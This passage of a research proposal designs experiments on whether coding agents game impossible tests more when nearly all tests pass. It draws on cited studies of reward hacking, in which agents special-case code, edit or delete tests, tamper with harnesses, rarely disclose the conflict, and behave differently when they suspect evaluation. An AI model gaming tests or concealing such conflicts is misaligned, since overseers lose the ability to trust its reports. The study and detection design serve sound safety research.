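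The prompt would require the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged and finish the task, which the project accepts when all tests pass. The agent could run the test suite up to ten times. The wording would need a pilot, since small changes can have large effects. For example, *CheatBench* replaced a sentence about beating the best chess programs with one about playing "other players", and GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate in the chess task fell from 90% to 15% (20 games under each prompt).

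To give the agent an honest alternative to gaming, the experiment would also let it stop at any time and provide a tool for reporting a faulty test. Filing a report wouldn't end the run, so an agent could report a fault and still game the test. The researchers would therefore record disclosure separately from gaming. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of episodes, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%.

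Automatic checks could find most cases of test gaming. Ozer and Nti restored the original tests and ran the agent's final code against them. Correct code fails an impossible test, so a pass suggests special-casing. A second check could find test editing by running the agent's version of the tests against the original correct code. If an impossible test now passes or is missing, the agent has edited or deleted it.

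Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, used a similar check on tests that had correctly caught broken code. They ran each edited test with that code in a clean directory and turned off markers that skip a test or treat its failure as expected. They also distinguished edits that changed the expected result from edits that changed the input to avoid the fault, which are easier to miss.

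Two judges would then sort the changes into special-casing, test editing and harness tampering, without knowing how many tests had failed. *The Verification Horizon* has a similar scheme, which counts changes to stored expected outputs as tampering with the tests. It also describes an agent that created a new file in a test folder after being told not to modify tests. The judges would need a rule for such cases, because an extra file may break an instruction without making any failing test pass.

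A judge who sees sixteen special cases will guess the condition, so each judge should see one randomly chosen change at a time. The researchers should also remove test counts and comments such as "last one left". Changes to small libraries are easier to judge. The AI judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on self-contained problems, but far less on SWE-bench.

Solvable controls would be a matching set of runs in which the same numbers of tests fail because the code lacks rules that the agent can add. These runs would show whether agents game sound tests when nearly all tests pass, and whether the judges mistake honest repairs for gaming. The fixable tests should be equally hard in every group. Researchers could measure difficulty as Li and colleagues did, labelling tests easy, medium or hard by how often programs from three models passed them.

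*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends two further checks. The first compares two samples collected under identical conditions, so any apparent effect must be an error. The second includes a change with a known effect. Here, that could be a strict prompt, which should reduce gaming. If the experiment doesn't detect that reduction, it probably can't detect a near-miss effect either.

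### How many runs would it take?

Suppose agents game in 40% of runs with eight impossible tests and 55% with one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

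Here p₁ = 0.40, p₂ = 0.55 and their average, p̄, is 0.475. The numerator is about 3.89 and the denominator is 0.0225, so each group needs about 173 runs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of power calculation.

Five groups of 173 make 865 runs for each model, or 1,730 with the solvable controls. Ozer and Nti paid $20.56 for 240 episodes with two models, or about nine cents per episode. At that price, 1,730 runs would cost about $150, although larger models and longer tasks would cost more.

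The figure of 173 assumes that every run is independent. Runs on the same task tend to turn out alike, so each repeat adds less information than a new task. If m runs share each task and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose ρ is 0.3 and each group has its own 100 tasks. With three runs per task, the factor is 1.6, so each group's 300 runs are equivalent to about 188 independent ones, more than the 173 needed. With only 20 tasks per group, even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to no more than about 67 independent runs, so the study could never reach the required number.

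Using the same tasks in every group largely avoids this problem, because differences between tasks cancel out. If the effect were equally large on every task, about 120 runs per group would be enough in this example. In practice the effect will vary between tasks, so the researchers should still treat the task as the unit when they calculate uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this by resampling whole questions. It also cites research that found the usual standard errors in language-model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small.

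The main analysis should be a single test, chosen in advance, for a trend across all five groups. Comparing every pair would take ten tests, which would raise the risk of a false positive unless the researchers corrected for it.

Showing that there is no meaningful gradient takes many more runs. A non-significant result from 173 runs per group could easily occur even if the true rates differed by five percentage points. If the true rate is 40% in both groups, researchers would need about 1,650 runs in each to have an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than five points. They should decide before they start the largest difference they would ignore.

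### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing its honesty. This would especially distort the results if sixteen contradictory tests looked more artificial than one. Agents in the group with sixteen might then game the tests less because they were suspicious, and the results would show a false near-miss gradient.

It is unclear whether suspecting that they are being evaluated makes agents cheat less. On *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they voiced this suspicion and 62.3% of the others, but the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. An agent can also suspect an evaluation without mentioning it, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats voiced suspicion as a lower bound on actual suspicion. The paper also cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes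 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed this suspicion inside the model.

Starting from real sessions may make test scenarios more realistic. When Lim and Neo asked an AI judge to compare transcripts with other real sessions, it chose their continued sessions as the more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that a model had invented from scratch. Only 5 of their 900 continuations contained possible signs of suspicion. But another model wrote the tool results in the continued sessions, so a near-miss study should run the tests for real to ensure that the reported failures always match the code.

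After each run, researchers could also ask the agent to estimate the probability that it was being evaluated, then compare the answers across groups. If suspicion rises with the number of impossible tests, a fall in gaming would be hard to interpret.

### Histories the agent didn't write

The experiment with 0, 5 or 15 earlier failures depends on the agent treating those attempts as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models can tell when someone has inserted text into their earlier replies. In one set of conversations about everyday preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that opposed its usual choice and raised no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without identifying the text as inserted.

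Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful SWE-bench runs as their own than failed ones. An agent might therefore be more likely to disown fifteen failures than fifteen successful steps, which would weaken the apparent effect of failure. But when Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned the inserted replies.

Using histories from the same model, in exactly the same format, should make the agent less likely to suspect that it didn't make the earlier attempts. The format matters because Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden tags, added by the evaluation software, as a sign that earlier messages weren't its own. After the run, the researchers could ask the agent whether the earlier attempts were its own and check whether its answers differ between conditions.

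Replacing an agent's full history with a summary could change an experiment's result. Liang and colleagues had models do harmless chores and then risky tasks, carrying information forward as either a complete transcript or the model's own notes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, notes usually led to more unsafe actions than transcripts of the same chores. Likewise, a note reading "failed 15 times" might affect an agent differently from a full record of the fifteen failures.

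### Rates near 0% or 100%, and differences between models

The experiment needs a model that games tests only some of the time, because a rate stuck at 0% or 100% can't change with the share of tests that pass. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen on two tasks, and only one left room for a clear increase in gaming. If gaming is rare, the experiment also needs many runs. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 runs per group.

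Researchers can use a pilot to find a prompt that produces a moderate rate of test gaming. Ozer and Nti replaced the shortcuts in their hypothetical dilemmas with less clear-cut ones after models chose the shortcut in only 2 of 136 pilot answers. In a coding study, taking that approach too far could make it unclear whether the agent has broken the rules, so it would be safer to change how strongly the prompt emphasises passing the tests.

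Researchers must choose the prompt before they see how gaming varies with the share of tests passing, and use the same prompt in every group. They would learn whether agents given that prompt game tests more when nearly all pass, but the prompt may make gaming more common than it is in ordinary use.

Each model needs its own estimate. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, notes from legitimate test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 29% to 74% but barely changed Claude Fable 5's, so an average would describe neither model. The surrounding software can matter just as much. *CheatBench* reports that Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its developer's own agent software and 96.6% in a general-purpose program. Each model should use the same software in every group, and any link between the share of tests passing and cheating found with one program would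 need checking with another.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The leftover-test and no-effect hypotheses make the same predictions in all six experiments, because every failing test is impossible. The solvable controls can distinguish the two hypotheses, so the table lists these controls in their own row. More than one hypothesis may be partly right, in which case the results would combine predictions from several columns.

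| Experiment | Near-miss gradient | Accumulated failures | Leftover tests | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 impossible tests among 40 | Most gaming with one, least with sixteen | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| One impossible test in a suite of 2 to 200 | More gaming in larger suites if the pass fraction matters; no difference if only the number of failures does | No difference | No difference if agents trust the code equally | No difference |
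| Number of passing tests shown or hidden | More gaming when shown | No difference | No difference if agents trust the code equally | No difference |
| One or eight failing tests, after 0, 5 or 15 failed attempts | More gaming with one failing test | More gaming after more failed attempts | No difference | No difference |
| Cutoff of 100% or 90%, with 35 of 40 tests passing | More gaming with the 90% cutoff, unless the effect is a fixed habit | No difference | No difference | No difference |
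| All-or-nothing or partial-credit training, then 1 to 16 impossible tests | Steeper gradient after all-or-nothing training if rewards cause it | No gradient after either | No gradient after either | No gradient after either |
| Solvable controls: impossible or fixable tests, with equal numbers failing | More gaming near a full pass with both kinds of test | No difference after equal numbers of failed attempts | More gaming with impossible tests | No difference |
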